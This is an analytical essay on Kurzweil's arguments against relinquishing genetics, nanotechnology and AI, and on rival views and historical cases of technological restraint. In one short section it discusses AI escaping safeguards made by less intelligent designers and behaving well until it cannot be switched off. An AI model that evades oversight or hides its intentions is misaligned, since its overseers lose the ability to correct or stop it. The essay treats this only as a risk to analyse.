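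He also supports a ban on replicators that contain their own copying instructions. Merkle had designed an alternative, the broadcast architecture, which Freitas and Merkle (2004) explain in detail in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. Living things and most earlier replicator designs carry a complete plan of themselves. Merkle instead keeps the plan in one central computer, which sends simple instructions to a great many tiny constructors, for instance as changes in pressure. In an example Freitas and Merkle quote, a constructor can move its arm one nanometre to the left when told to, but holds no plan of what it is building. A constructor that escaped could therefore do nothing. In Kurzweil's description, a device has to fetch its replication codes from a secure server and must not pass them on to its copies.

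Kurzweil says this arrangement is impossible in biology, so in one respect nanotechnology can be safer than biotechnology. Freitas and Merkle say living cells already use it, because the nucleus sends chemical instructions to up to ten million ribosomes, the structures that assemble proteins. Both statements can be true. Ribosomes depend on instructions from elsewhere in the cell, but the cell carries its own DNA, so a germ that escapes from a laboratory takes its full instructions with it.

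Kurzweil's interstellar probes could not use the broadcast architecture either. The nearest star is more than four light-years away, so a probe there would wait over eight years for a reply from a server on Earth. The probes would have to carry their own instructions, which makes them an exception to both bans he supports.

### Why the rules would not stop an attacker

Kurzweil expects these rules to work against accidents, but he admits that a determined and destructive opponent could defeat every layer. His example is the broadcast architecture. Designers can make a device destroy its codes after use, but an attacker can alter the device to pass them on. If the designers give it too little memory to hold the full code, the attacker can add more. Encryption and expiry dates might help, but Kurzweil points out how easily people stripped the copy protection from music files.

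In the later guidelines, *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, Jacobstein (2006) also concedes that a sophisticated adversary could get round most guidelines and built-in controls, and he suggests that stopping one may take active monitoring and an immune system. Peterson made the same distinction between accidents and attacks in her testimony to Congress, *Molecular Manufacturing* (2003), and offered the safety rules as an answer to accidents. For deliberate abuse, which she thought the most serious problem, she wanted the democracies to run an open international research programme alongside a project on verifying arms control.

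The guidelines were also voluntary, and Jacobstein admits that open discussion of long-term risks and possible regulation "made acceptance difficult". Freitas and Merkle report that the first company to support the guidelines was Zyvex, a nanotechnology firm where both men worked and whose board Kurzweil had joined by 2003. They also describe how the guidelines briefly reached Congress. The House, in its version of the 2003 nanotechnology bill, asked for a study of whether the country needed standards for self-replicating machines, encryption and defensive technologies. The final law called only for a study of whether molecular self-assembly was technically feasible.

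Lewis (2009), in an essay comparing nanotechnology with the early years of genetic engineering, complained that the guidelines concentrated far too much on replicators. He thought self-replicating nanotechnology was still decades away and that none of the next decade's basic work had to wait for rules about it. If he was right, researchers in Kurzweil's best example of fine-grained relinquishment were asked to give up something that none of them could build, so we learn little from it about whether they would obey a narrow rule that meant losing a result, a patent or a contract.

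### The defence programme

Kurzweil ended his 2005 chapter with a list of recommendations. The most urgent was to spend tens of billions of dollars a year on defensive technologies, a sum he put at less than 1 per cent of national income. Most of the money would go first to antiviral medicine, because he thought genetic engineering was already dangerous. Spending on defences against nanotechnology and AI would grow as molecular manufacturing and human-level AI came closer. He thought it was too early to develop specific defences against nanobots, because people had only a general idea of what they would be defending against.

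The antiviral research is partly an answer to Joy's complaint that a defender has to stop every virus, including unknown ones. Kurzweil agrees that there will be no time to devise a separate remedy for each new threat, so he wants treatments that work against many. His favourite candidate was RNA interference, which blocks the activity of chosen genes. Virtually every infection depends on gene activity at some stage, so the same method could in principle work against nearly all of them. However, each drug has to match the gene it blocks, so someone would still need to identify a new virus and design a drug for it.

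To provide early warning, Kurzweil proposed a worldwide programme that would confidentially test blood serum from random people for unfamiliar proteins or genetic sequences. He says public health authorities had wanted a similar programme for many years but had never received enough money for it.

Kurzweil also wanted medicines to be approved faster. He told Congress in 2003 that a bioterrorist does not have to submit his inventions to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but the scientists working on defences do. Those scientists also cannot ethically expose volunteers to a lethal agent to find out whether a drug works. He wanted regulators to accept animal tests and simulations instead, and then to go further, though it is unclear how much further. In the book he asks the public to tolerate more risk, but he doesn't name a safety test that regulators should drop.

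Kurzweil would also strengthen the World Health Organization, which had helped to coordinate the response to the SARS outbreak of 2003. He accepts that targeted, temporary moratoriums may sometimes be necessary, as with recombinant DNA in 1975, though probably not for nanotechnology. He thinks governments need to act pre-emptively against terrorists who have weapons of mass destruction, and to give intelligence agencies the most powerful tools available. He writes that once people have software running in their bodies and brains, the authorities will sometimes have a legitimate need to monitor it.

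Kurzweil acknowledges that governments could easily abuse such powers and hopes for a "middle road" that preserves privacy. But one of his main objections to broad relinquishment is that only a tyranny could enforce it. A government able to inspect the software in its citizens' brains would already have much of what a tyranny needs, so his alternative might not leave people freer than Joy's inspectors would.

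### Why he thinks defenders can keep up

Kurzweil says that by the time the future weapons people fear exist, defensive knowledge will have grown too. He thinks calls for relinquishment are persuasive because people imagine those weapons loose in today's unprepared world. In a *CIO Magazine* article that the Foresight Institute excerpted, he described this as a race with no alternative. He thinks open knowledge helps to win it, because responsible people can respond quickly to a threat only if they already understand the underlying technology.

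Because attackers can read the same journals, Kurzweil must also assume that defenders will gain more from openness than attackers do. This is plausible where defenders are far more numerous and better funded, but less so where one published recipe is enough for an attack and the cure takes years. Kurzweil himself objected to publishing the 1918 influenza genome.

His evidence is the computer virus, a self-replicating threat that an almost unregulated industry had kept to a nuisance. He answers the objection that computer viruses rarely kill anyone by arguing that this only makes people readier to release them and less determined to stop them. He is probably right about both, but the comparison makes defence look easier than it would be against a biological virus. A programmer can send a repair to millions of machines within hours and restore lost files from a copy, but a vaccine takes months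 to make and cannot bring back patients who have died. The software industry could also survive many failures while it learned.

Kurzweil says defences should stay a step or more ahead of the weapons, "or at least no more than a quick step behind". Whether a quick step behind is good enough depends on the weapon. Ten minutes before the end of his two-stage gray goo attack, the nanobots would have six doublings left and would have consumed less than 2 per cent of what they were going to destroy. Nobody could design a response in the time left, so the defence would have to be in place everywhere before the attack began.

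### An immune system that could turn on its host

Freitas had proposed a planetary immune system that did not copy itself, in which factories around the world would make defenders when a threat appeared. Kurzweil thinks this would suffice in the early stages. But a fixed set of factories makes defenders at a steady rate while the attackers keep doubling, so with enough time and material the attackers will outnumber the defenders. He therefore expects that the defenders will one day have to replicate too. Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, lists physical limits on runaway replicators, such as their energy needs and the speed at which they can travel, but he considers people's readiness to stop them the most important limit.

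Joy objects that such a shield could attack the biosphere. Kurzweil answers that nobody would give up their immune system to avoid autoimmune disease, since most people would die within weeks without one. He adds that a technological immune system will develop through a series of small responses, whether or not anyone plans it, as protection against computer viruses did.

Kurzweil is franker about the danger in an imaginary conversation at the end of the chapter. In it, Charles Darwin remarks that defensive nanobots spread thinly through all living matter look just like the first stage of the gray goo attack, and that a hacker could change their software. Kurzweil replies, "we'll have to be careful about that, won't we?" He then concedes that a software virus could turn the nanobot immune system into a stealthy destroyer.

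The comparison with the body has two weaknesses. First, evolution produced the human immune system over millions of years and an enormous number of bodies, and a fault in one person's immune system kills only that person, but a planetary system can be tested on only one biosphere. Second, people need immune systems because germs already exist, and hostile nanobots do not. If everyone could be kept from building them, as Joy hoped, the shield would add a danger without removing any. Kurzweil's answer to Joy therefore depends on his claim that someone will build the attackers anyway.

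### What became of the forecasts

Kurzweil attached dates to several of these dangers and defences, and most of the dates have now arrived.

| What Kurzweil expected in 2005 | When | The position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dust-sized devices carry out reconnaissance | Before 2010 | No such device is publicly known to have entered service by then |
| Technology can protect the Earth from asteroids | Within one or two decades | Partly right: in 2022 a NASA spacecraft hit a small asteroid and changed its orbit |
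| People must start putting defences against nanotechnology in place | Late 2010s | Nobody has built the self-replicating nanobots that would make them necessary |
| Nanobot-based antivirals close the window for engineered viruses | 2020s | No such treatment exists |
| A nanotechnology immune system is a great political issue | 2020s and 2030s | It has not become one |

The antiviral forecast matters most, because it was his reason for thinking the danger from genetic engineering would be temporary. He predicted "fully effective" protection, and in an endnote he cited in support papers by Freitas on artificial white blood cells, which existed only as a design. A few years of the decade remain, but nothing close to a working nanobot is in sight. RNA interference did become a real medicine, but the first approved drug, in 2018, treated a rare inherited disease, not an infection.

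The response to Covid-19 better showed what defence could do with ordinary tools. Regulators authorised the first vaccines about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, which is good evidence for Kurzweil's belief that approval can go much faster in an emergency. By then, the official death toll was about 1.5 million. An engineered virus that spread as easily and killed most of the people it infected would have been a catastrophe long before the vaccine arrived.

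The missed dates also upset the order of his plan. Kurzweil expected nanobots to end the danger from engineered viruses, and then AI to end the danger from hostile nanobots by keeping defences ahead of them. But nanotechnology has fallen far behind AI, so people may have to deal with very capable AI while engineered viruses are still a danger.

### No absolute protection against AI

Kurzweil's sequence has no technology after AI that could deal with it. "Inherently there will be no absolute protection against strong AI," he writes, using "strong AI" for machines at or above human intelligence. He argues that safeguards such as the broadcast architecture work because the devices they control are too simple to get round them, but a more intelligent system will always find a way past measures that a less intelligent one devised. He cites the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who warned that nobody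 could recall a self-improving AI and that its designers would have to get it right the first time.

Kurzweil's strategy is to make AI more likely to share human values. He wants an open market in which AI develops in small steps and each step has to win customers. He expects people to build the technology into their bodies and brains, so that it will reflect their values "because it will be us". In the meantime, he thinks society should promote liberty, tolerance and respect for knowledge. He admits that this strategy is vague and "certainly not foolproof".

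A market would probably remove many products that behave badly in ways customers notice. It would do much less about a system that behaves well until nobody can switch it off, which is the case Yudkowsky had in mind. Kurzweil's other hope, that AI will be part of us, depends on our merging with it before any separate system becomes dangerous. For pathogens and nanobots, he can at least describe what a defence would do. He has no comparable defence for AI, so his case against banning it depends almost entirely on his claims that a ban would fail and would leave the work to worse people.

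## Others who rejected the call, and their different reasons

Before Kurzweil, the mathematician John von Neumann in 1955 and Eric Drexler in 1986 had argued that a ban on a dangerous technology would fail. Some people rejected Joy's proposal for reasons different from Kurzweil's. Some doubted the danger or thought that nobody could judge it in advance, and one critic would have refused a ban even if it made people safer.

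### Von Neumann and Drexler on why bans fail

Von Neumann had worked on the hydrogen bomb and was a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission. In *Can we survive technology?* (1955), he argued that the world had become too small for its technology. Since the mid-18th century, countries had absorbed the strains of industrial growth by spreading over more territory, and they were now running out of room.

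Von Neumann dismissed bans on particular technologies as a "pseudosolution". He argued that the parts of technology and science depend on one another so closely that, in the long run, only an end to all technical progress would stop any one of them. He also argued that useful and harmful techniques lie too close together for anyone to keep them apart for long. As evidence, he cited officials' attempts to separate classified military science from open science, which succeeded for perhaps five years. He guessed that a division into useful and harmful subjects would dissolve within ten.

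A ban would also have to last, and whoever broke it would gain a military advantage, so someone would have to enforce it worldwide. But nations could create an authority strong enough to do that only after settling their conflicts. Von Neumann's last point, which he thought the most important, was that prohibition went against the whole spirit of the industrial age, and people would accept it only after the disasters they feared had happened.

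Von Neumann made most of Kurzweil's inevitability claim 45 years earlier. He would have been a better authority than Kaczynski for the entanglement claim, since he knew from experience how hard it was to keep the two kinds of work apart. But his evidence is about secrets, and a rival can rediscover a secret without breaking any rule. His point about enforcement is neater than Kurzweil's because it doesn't depend on tyranny, but it is too strong. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention during the Cold War, so enemies can at least agree to a ban, whether or not they keep it.

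Von Neumann had none of Kurzweil's confidence in defence. He feared that even a minor nuclear invention could decide a war before anyone could devise a countermeasure. He would have liked to abolish war but doubted people would manage it, and could recommend only "a long sequence of small, correct decisions". A reader can therefore accept nearly all of Kurzweil's case against bans without sharing his hope that defenders will keep up.

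In the chapter "Strategies and Survival" of *Engines of Creation*, Drexler considered three ways of stopping the technology that could produce dangerous replicators. A ban in one country would give other countries the lead. A treaty would be very hard to verify, because small laboratories are easy to hide and a successful cheat could gain enormous power. Suppression by force would require one state to dominate all the others, including rivals with nuclear weapons. He wanted the democracies to keep the lead and use it to build defences.

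| | Von Neumann, 1955 | Drexler, 1986 | Kurzweil, 2000–2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why nobody can remove one technology | Useful and harmful techniques lie too close together | Progress in several fields leads to it | The fields depend on one another, and everything is getting smaller |
| Why a country won't stop alone | Breaking a ban brings military advantage | Rivals would take the lead | It would be economic suicide |
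| What a worldwide ban would take | An authority that could exist only once nations had settled their conflicts | A treaty that is very hard to verify, or conquest | A worldwide tyranny |
| What to do instead | Use good judgement from day to day | Keep the lead and build shields | Ban a few designs and pay for defences |

Drexler's argument is narrower than Kurzweil's and in some ways easier to defend. It applies to a technology that people can develop in secret and that would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. Kurzweil extends the same reasoning to competition between firms, which laws can restrain.

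### Would a ban be right even if it worked?

In Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), the philosopher Max More credited Kurzweil with already making the case that relinquishment cannot work. The institute promoted transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to go beyond their biological limits. More pointed out that governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are terrifying and relatively easy to detect. He saw no prospect that six billion people would give up technologies with far greater benefits. He therefore thought a voluntary ban was a utopian fantasy, and that enforcing a ban would create a "frightening dystopia".

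More also objects on moral grounds. He compares Joy's reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that belief in God is the best bet because believers give up little and may gain an infinite reward. More thinks Joy makes relinquishment look like a similarly good bet by assuming that people would give up little and greatly reduce the risk. More puts its chance of success at practically zero, and he counts among the losses everyone who would die of diseases that the new technologies might cure. He describes ageing and death as a "serial extinction" of humanity that people have learned to tolerate.

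He then goes further than Kurzweil, arguing that even if relinquishment improved the odds of survival, it would not be the most ethical choice for people who value the free search for knowledge and the drive to transcend human limits. This is hard to maintain if the danger is as great as Joy believed, because More's own values give him a strong reason to protect the species that would pursue those goals. His moral argument therefore works best if the risk is small or a ban is useless, which brings him back to the practical argument he shares with Kurzweil.

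In 2004 More set out the proactionary principle, which holds that the freedom to innovate is highly valuable and that decision-makers should count the harms of a restriction, including lost opportunities, as fully as the harms of the technology. Any restriction should be proportionate to the likelihood and size of the technology's harm. Kurzweil cited the principle with approval the following year. But it doesn't rule out a ban. Someone who agreed with Joy that the chance of a civilisation-changing disaster might be as high as 50 per cent could apply the principle carefully and decide that a ban was proportionate.

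The physicist Freeman Dyson also objected on principle, but to much less of what Joy wanted. He debated Joy in January 2001 at the World Economic Forum in Davos, where he had agreed to argue an extreme libertarian position to make the debate interesting. In *The New York Review of Books* in February 2003, Dyson recalled telling Joy that the dangers were real, and quoted five first steps Joy had published in the *Washington Post*. Besides Joy's familiar proposals for an oath and insurance, the list called for an international body to examine the dangers in public, international control of dangerous knowledge and technologies, and relinquishment of the most dangerous of them. Dyson attacked only the last two, because he thought limits on the pursuit of knowledge amounted to censorship.

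Dyson took his argument from *Areopagitica*, John Milton's 1644 speech against the licensing of books. Milton accepted punishing a harmful book after publication, but he opposed letting a censor stop it beforehand. Dyson suggested replacing "book" with "experiment". Milton also made a version of the entanglement claim, that sin and virtue are made of the same matter: "remove that, and ye remove them both alike".

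Dyson's comparison of dangerous technologies to dangerous books is weakest for the dangers that most worried Joy. Punishing an offence afterwards protects people only if enough of them survive it. Dyson replies that Parliament also had reason to fear lethal and irreversible harm, since religious books had helped to cause civil war. But a pathogen can spread without persuading anyone, whereas a dangerous book has to persuade its readers, who may also read replies to it.

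Dyson was also less opposed to restrictions than his libertarian role suggests. He called the biologists' halt to gene-splicing experiments in the 1970s "a shining example of responsible citizenship", even though the rules that followed forbade the most dangerous experiments before anyone had tried them. He seems to object to outside authorities censoring research, not to scientists restraining themselves. He also defended the Biological Weapons Convention. The Soviet Union had broken it on a large scale, and Dyson accepted that nobody could verify it, but he thought the world was far better off with it because it gave other countries legal grounds to complain and act. For this ban at least, he would have rejected Kurzweil's claim that bans make things worse by driving work underground.

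### Was the danger real, and could anyone foresee it?

George Gilder, a technology writer who hosted the conference where Joy met Kurzweil, and his colleague Richard Vigilante replied to Joy in *The American Spectator* in 2001. They doubted that the dangers were real. Kurzweil also opposed relinquishment, but he answered that the dangers were feasible and that people should take them seriously. Sid Karin, who directed a national computing partnership, also disagreed with most of Joy's analysis, though he welcomed the debate. He asked why Joy had named only three fields when computing, which both men knew best, already raised hard questions, such as whether to implant tracking chips in small children.

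Kurzweil thought that sceptics underestimated the danger because they expected technology to keep advancing at its present speed. In Partisan Review (2002), he described a discussion at Harvard in which a Nobel Prize-winning biologist said that runaway nanotechnology would not appear for a hundred years. Kurzweil replied that this was a good estimate at the current rate of progress, but the rate was doubling every ten years. On that assumption, a hundred years of progress at the current rate would take about thirty years, which would bring the danger to the early 2030s. In his exchange with Michael Dertouzos in MIT Technology Review, he reported a consensus among nanotechnologists that self-replication would be feasible in the 2020s, if not sooner.

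So far the biologist's estimate looks better than Kurzweil's. Kurzweil's arithmetic is correct, but he assumes that the acceleration he saw in computing also applies to building molecular machines. The doubters have a much weaker case on genetics, because germs already copy themselves.

Dertouzos, who ran MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science, argued that people cannot judge a technology's consequences well enough to decide which technologies to give up. In a column that the Foresight Institute excerpted, he asked whether cars had been good or bad for society. He thought that if nobody can settle that even with hindsight, Joy could not expect people to judge a technology in advance. Dertouzos didn't claim to know that the machines were impossible, but he wanted to wait and see whether the dangers had any basis beyond imagination.

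Kurzweil called this point irrelevant, replying that people don't have to foresee every use of a technology to see the danger in every college biotechnology laboratory being able to make self-replicating pathogens. This is a good answer, because judging the car requires weighing many mixed effects, but judging a machine or germ that could kill everyone does not. Waiting for evidence is also a poor policy if the first clear evidence would be the catastrophe itself. And if people can't judge new technologies, they can't know that it is right to continue with them either.

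Dertouzos was calm for another reason: he believed that the ratio of good to evil uses of a technology matches the ratio of good to evil people, which stays fairly constant through the ages. Joy could accept this and be just as worried, because he feared that each murderous person would be able to do more harm, even if such people remained the same share of the population.

### Society as the missing brake

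John Seely Brown, who had directed Xerox's PARC research centre, and the researcher Paul Duguid objected to how both Joy and Kurzweil predicted the future. In *Don't Count Society Out* (2001), they argued that optimists and pessimists both tend to predict the future from the technology alone, leaving out the governments, courts, customers and protest movements that shape it.

Their main example is nuclear power. In 1940 a physicist named R. M. Langer predicted that households would run on their own supply of uranium, and he called the remaining problems "difficulties of detail". As late as 1974, experts expected about 4,000 nuclear plants in the United States by the end of the century. There were about 100. (Von Neumann had made the same kind of mistake, suggesting in 1955 that energy might be free within a few decades.)

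Brown and Duguid then describe genetically modified food, an example that Winner later put to Congress. In the late 1990s it seemed unstoppable to supporters and opponents alike, but companies soon faced resistance well beyond Europe, including protests in India and boycotts elsewhere in Asia. Aventis had earned less than $1 million from licensing StarLink, a modified maize, and was paying hundreds of millions to deal with crops that StarLink had contaminated. The example helps to answer Joy's complaint that nobody had any brakes.

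They answer the fear of self-replication by arguing that nothing copies itself without a suitable environment. Thomas Malthus made a similar forecast about people, which by their calculation implied a population 256 times larger by 2000 and only nine times as much food. The population actually grew about sixfold, and food production kept pace. They argue that artificial replicators will at first be fragile and depend on special conditions that people control. A virus that kills too efficiently destroys the hosts it needs, and human hosts can organise against it.

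The argument about fragility is convincing for nanobots but doesn't help much with an engineered germ, because human bodies already provide the environment it needs. A virus that spreads for two weeks before it kills would not soon run out of hosts. The social brakes have a similar limit. Consumers can ruin a company that needs them to buy its maize, but they have no such power over a terrorist or an army. Brown and Duguid were also too dismissive of AI. They wrote that people were still waiting for computers to process natural language, which computers now do fluently.

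Still, they thought Joy's alarm was useful, since a warning can prompt the action that prevents the disaster. They wanted radically new institutions, like those Americans created in the early 20th century after rapid industrial change, or the agencies that followed the atomic bomb. They didn't say what the new institutions would be, or how to stop someone who wanted to cause a catastrophe.

### Changing the order instead of stopping

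In a 2002 paper on existential risks, meaning risks that could end humanity or permanently ruin its future, the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that it is probably impossible to prevent a feasible technology with large commercial potential. An imperfect ban might be good enough for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but a single breach could be fatal with nanobots that replicate in nature. He thought people could still affect how fast different technologies arrive and in what order. He therefore proposed differential technological development, a policy of slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones.

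Kurzweil and Bostrom both want to speed up defences, but Kurzweil would let most of the rest of each field proceed at full speed, while Bostrom would also delay the dangerous parts. Suppose a weapon is twenty years away and the defence against it twenty-five. If extra money for the field brings both five years closer, patients may get their cures sooner, but everyone still faces five years without protection. If an imperfect ban delays the weapon by six years without delaying the defence, the defence arrives first. Bostrom therefore values even a temporary delay. Von Neumann had dismissed separating useful from harmful work for only ten years because he wanted a permanent solution.

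Kurzweil thinks open progress favours defenders, but Bostrom thinks research that helps attack and defence equally does not improve security unless responsible countries do it and so increase their lead. Bostrom also wants defences against nanotechnology in place before many independent powers can attack with it, whereas Kurzweil would accept defences that follow soon after the means of attack.

Bostrom's policy requires more foresight than Kurzweil's. Someone has to decide which research mainly helps attackers, and the entanglement claim applies here too, because a study of how a virus evades vaccines could help either side. Bostrom has clear cases, such as vaccines, sensors and protective equipment for defense and biological warfare agents for attack. Whether his policy could add anything to existing arms control and public health work depends on how much of a field falls between these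 clear cases.

### Which premise each critic denies

Joy's call depended on four claims, and his critics disagreed about which one was false. The claims were that the danger was real, that people could tell in advance which research was dangerous, that a ban would be feasible, and that it would be legitimate.

| Joy's premise | Who denies it | What could change their minds |
|---|---|---|
| The danger is real | Gilder and Vigilante; Brown and Duguid in part, since they expected damage but not extinction | A working replicator, or an engineered pandemic |
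| People can identify dangerous research in advance | Dertouzos | A good record of such forecasts |
| A ban is feasible | Kurzweil and More, with von Neumann and Drexler before them; Bostrom, if the ban has to be watertight | Cases in which countries gave up a field and kept to it |
| A ban is legitimate | More; Dyson, for knowledge but not for weapons | Probably no evidence, because they disagree with Joy about what free inquiry is worth |

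These objections conflict with one another, so they don't combine into one stronger case. Joy could quote Kurzweil against Gilder on the danger, and could quote Brown and Duguid against Kurzweil on whether society can slow technology down. The objection about feasibility is the easiest to check against history, since governments and scientists have tried to stop several lines of research.

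## Can a whole field of research be stopped?

Kurzweil says that only a worldwide tyranny could stop a field of technology. Whether history supports him depends on what "stop" means. It could mean that people never develop a technology, that they develop it decades later than they could have, that they develop it but decline to use it, or that only a few countries have it.

Kurzweil's claim is strong if stopping a technology means that nobody ever develops it, because a ban would then have to hold everywhere and for ever. It is weaker if stopping can also mean a long delay, or building a machine but never switching it on. Limiting a technology to a few countries would also have addressed much of Joy's worry, since he thought a few powerful organisations were manageable but millions of dangerous individuals were not.

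A case of restraint is weak evidence that a field can be stopped if nobody had a strong reason to pursue it, because most conceivable machines go unbuilt for lack of interest. Kurzweil says that stopping a field requires a tyranny, so the strongest counterexamples are cases in which democracies held back.

### Why "never" is hard to achieve

Inventors often arrive at the same thing independently. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone at the US patent office on the same day in 1876. If Bell had given up, the telephone would still have arrived at about the same time. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made separately, including calculus and the theory of natural selection.

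Nuclear research also continued, despite efforts to keep it secret. In early 1939, teams in Paris and New York found within weeks of each other that splitting a uranium atom releases the extra neutrons a chain reaction needs. Leo Szilard, one of the New York physicists, asked the others not to publish, but the Paris team did. The following year, physicists in the United States agreed to withhold such papers, which may have slowed the German bomb project but did not stop anyone permanently.

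The list is weaker evidence than it looks. Ogburn and Thomas could include only things people did discover, and rival discoverers were usually reading the same journals and seeking the same rewards. A rule that removed the money and prestige from a subject would discourage all of them at once.

Bostrom stated the general principle in a 2009 essay on the future of humanity. His technological completion conjecture is that, unless efforts to develop science and technology effectively cease, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. Suppose a forbidden machine would cost $10 billion to develop today, and progress in the permitted fields around it halves that cost every five years. After fifty years it would cost about $10 million. Thousands of companies and universities could then afford to develop it, so a ban would have to restrain them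 as well as the few governments that could afford it at first.

Bostrom's claim depends heavily on what the condition about effort covers. If he means effort in science as a whole, as he seems to, then a ban on one field will eventually fail so long as people carry on with the others. That is close to Kurzweil's view, but it is still a conjecture. If the condition applied to each field separately, the claim would be almost a truism, and a ban that really ended the effort in a field would be an exception to it. Bostrom also gives no date, so fifty years of restraint would not refute him. He would not think those years wasted, since he believes that the order in which technologies arrive may determine whether people survive them.

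### The countries that did not build the bomb

Nuclear weapons are the usual example of a technology that nobody could contain. As a presidential candidate in 1960, John F. Kennedy warned that 10, 15 or 20 nations would have a nuclear capacity by the end of 1964. The Carnegie Endowment's *JFK on Nuclear Weapons and Non-Proliferation* (2003) reprints his remarks. As president, he gave later dates in his forecasts to reporters on 21 March 1963, which Gard (2012) quotes in *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings*.

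| Kennedy's forecast | Nuclear powers he feared | Nuclear powers at that date |
|---|---|---|
| For the end of 1964 (made in 1960) | 10, 15 or 20 | 5 |
| For 1970 (made in 1963) | 10 | 5, and probably Israel |
| For 1975 (made in 1963) | 15 or 20 | 6 that had tested a device, and probably Israel |

Nine countries have nuclear weapons as of October 2026. In *The President's News Conference*, Kennedy (1963) thought that as many as 25 might have them at some time in the 1970s if the stalled talks on a nuclear test ban failed. Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States signed a partial ban that August.

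Yusuf (2009), in *Predicting Proliferation*, reviewed about sixty years of nuclear forecasts and found them far too pessimistic, with independent experts less accurate than the intelligence agencies. The early forecasters focused on which countries were technically able to build a bomb and paid too little attention to which ones wanted to. Every country that did build one had been on their lists of suspects, so they were right that ability mattered. But many countries that could have built a bomb never did. Kurzweil makes the same jump from what people will be able to build to what they will build.

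Some of the countries that held back had strong reasons to build nuclear weapons. South Korea and Taiwan, neither of them a democracy at the time, both faced dangerous neighbours and began work on weapons before stopping under American pressure. Sweden, a democracy outside any military alliance, worked towards a bomb for years before giving up in the late 1960s.

*Toward a More Proliferated World?* (2020), a report from the Washington security think tank CNAS, attributes the slow spread of nuclear weapons to treaties, American promises to defend allies, and tough penalties for countries caught trying to get them. None of this required a worldwide tyranny. But the promises are credible partly because the United States has nuclear weapons. Many countries did without their own bomb because an ally had one, and that arrangement couldn't work for a technology no country is supposed to have.

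Some governments may also have found it easy to forgo nuclear weapons because they had little interest in them. Pelopidas (2011), in *Oracles of Proliferation*, argues that American experts and policymakers have shared a "proliferation paradigm", a common view of the nuclear past and future that limits the policies they consider. If they exaggerated how many governments wanted the bomb, weak demand partly explains why fewer countries built it than predicted, and the treaties deserve less credit.

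Much of the history of nuclear weapons still supports Kurzweil's case. Nobody prevented the first atomic bomb, and the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949, five days after a US intelligence report had again given mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb. India, Pakistan and North Korea all tested weapons after the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. South Africa is the only country to have built its own nuclear weapons and then dismantled them. Nuclear weapons are also easier to police than genetic engineering, as Joy had conceded.

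### Human cloning

Human reproductive cloning is a better candidate for something that people could do but never have. Scottish scientists cloned Dolly the sheep from an adult cell in 1996, and many people expected a cloned baby within a few years of the announcement. Thirty years later, nobody has publicly shown one. A company founded by a religious sect claimed a birth in 2002 but never produced any proof.

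Some cloning research went ahead. In 2013 a team in Oregon made cloned human embryos and extracted stem cells from them, and in 2018 Chinese scientists announced that they had cloned two monkeys. Companies clone dogs and horses for customers. Cloning a person therefore looks difficult and dangerous, but a determined laboratory could probably do it.

The restraint came mostly from national laws and the disapproval of other scientists. Britain made reproductive cloning a crime in 2001, and many other democracies banned it too. The United States has never passed a federal ban, and in 2005 the United Nations agreed only on a non-binding declaration. If Kurzweil were right that only a worldwide tyranny can hold people back, this mix of laws and disapproval should have failed somewhere by now.

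But hardly anyone wanted a clone. Infertile couples can usually turn to other treatments, and neither an army nor a company gains much from a baby who is genetically identical to someone else. The risks were also plain. The Chinese team used 21 surrogate mothers to get its two healthy monkeys. Human cloning is also only one use of a technique, and biologists kept the rest of the field, so giving it up doesn't show that people would give up a whole field they valued.

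In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, treats human cloning and genetic modification together as an economically valuable technology. She says countries barely pursue it, without any explicit agreement between them, even though she thinks it would make them more competitive. Her argument is much stronger for engineering children's traits than for copying an adult. But a scientist in China has already edited the genes of babies, which weakens the argument there, although he went to prison for it.

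### A catalogue of technologies people declined

Grace argues more broadly that people make real choices about technology, and that the economic pressures on them are weaker than most people think. Her examples of valuable technologies slowed by concerns about safety or ethics include fracking, genetically modified food, nuclear energy, new recreational drugs and a good deal of medical research. In one example, from the 1970s to the 2000s, the US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. Although the ban came from a regulator in one democracy, no company elsewhere had brought a vaccine to patients by the time it ended.

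Progress can also be slow when nobody objects. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but according to Grace nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. This is good evidence that people don't always pursue a technology just because its benefits would be large. The example also fits Kurzweil's view quite well, because somebody did eventually develop penicillin, and fairly soon.

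Grace's colleagues have tried to find harder cases. For AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, a case counts only if someone might have expected to gain substantially from a technology and held back because of harm to others. *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives estimates for the three cases the group has investigated. The table also includes ozone-damaging chemicals, a case the group has listed but not investigated.

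| Technology | What people held back from | Incentive to go ahead | Who held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering against global warming | Experiments, and any large-scale use | Perhaps $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century, shared by most of the world | Scientists and environmental groups |
| Nuclear power | New plants, in some countries | Perhaps $1–10 billion a year | Voters, legislatures and regulators |
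| Vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers | A Covid-19 trial of this kind before the first vaccines were approved | Perhaps $1–10 trillion, of which a drug company could keep only a little | Ethics boards and drug companies |
| Ozone-damaging chemicals | Nearly all production, after a 1987 treaty | Large at first, then small once firms had substitutes | Almost every government |

Most of this restraint happened in democracies, often through ordinary institutions. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* explains how an ethics board can hold up something worth billions. Its members get blamed for approving a trial that goes badly, but they get little credit for one that goes well, and nobody holds them accountable for refusing a good one. Strong social norms also support the board's decisions. A drug company that infected volunteers against the rules might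 have lost its standing with doctors and gone out of business.

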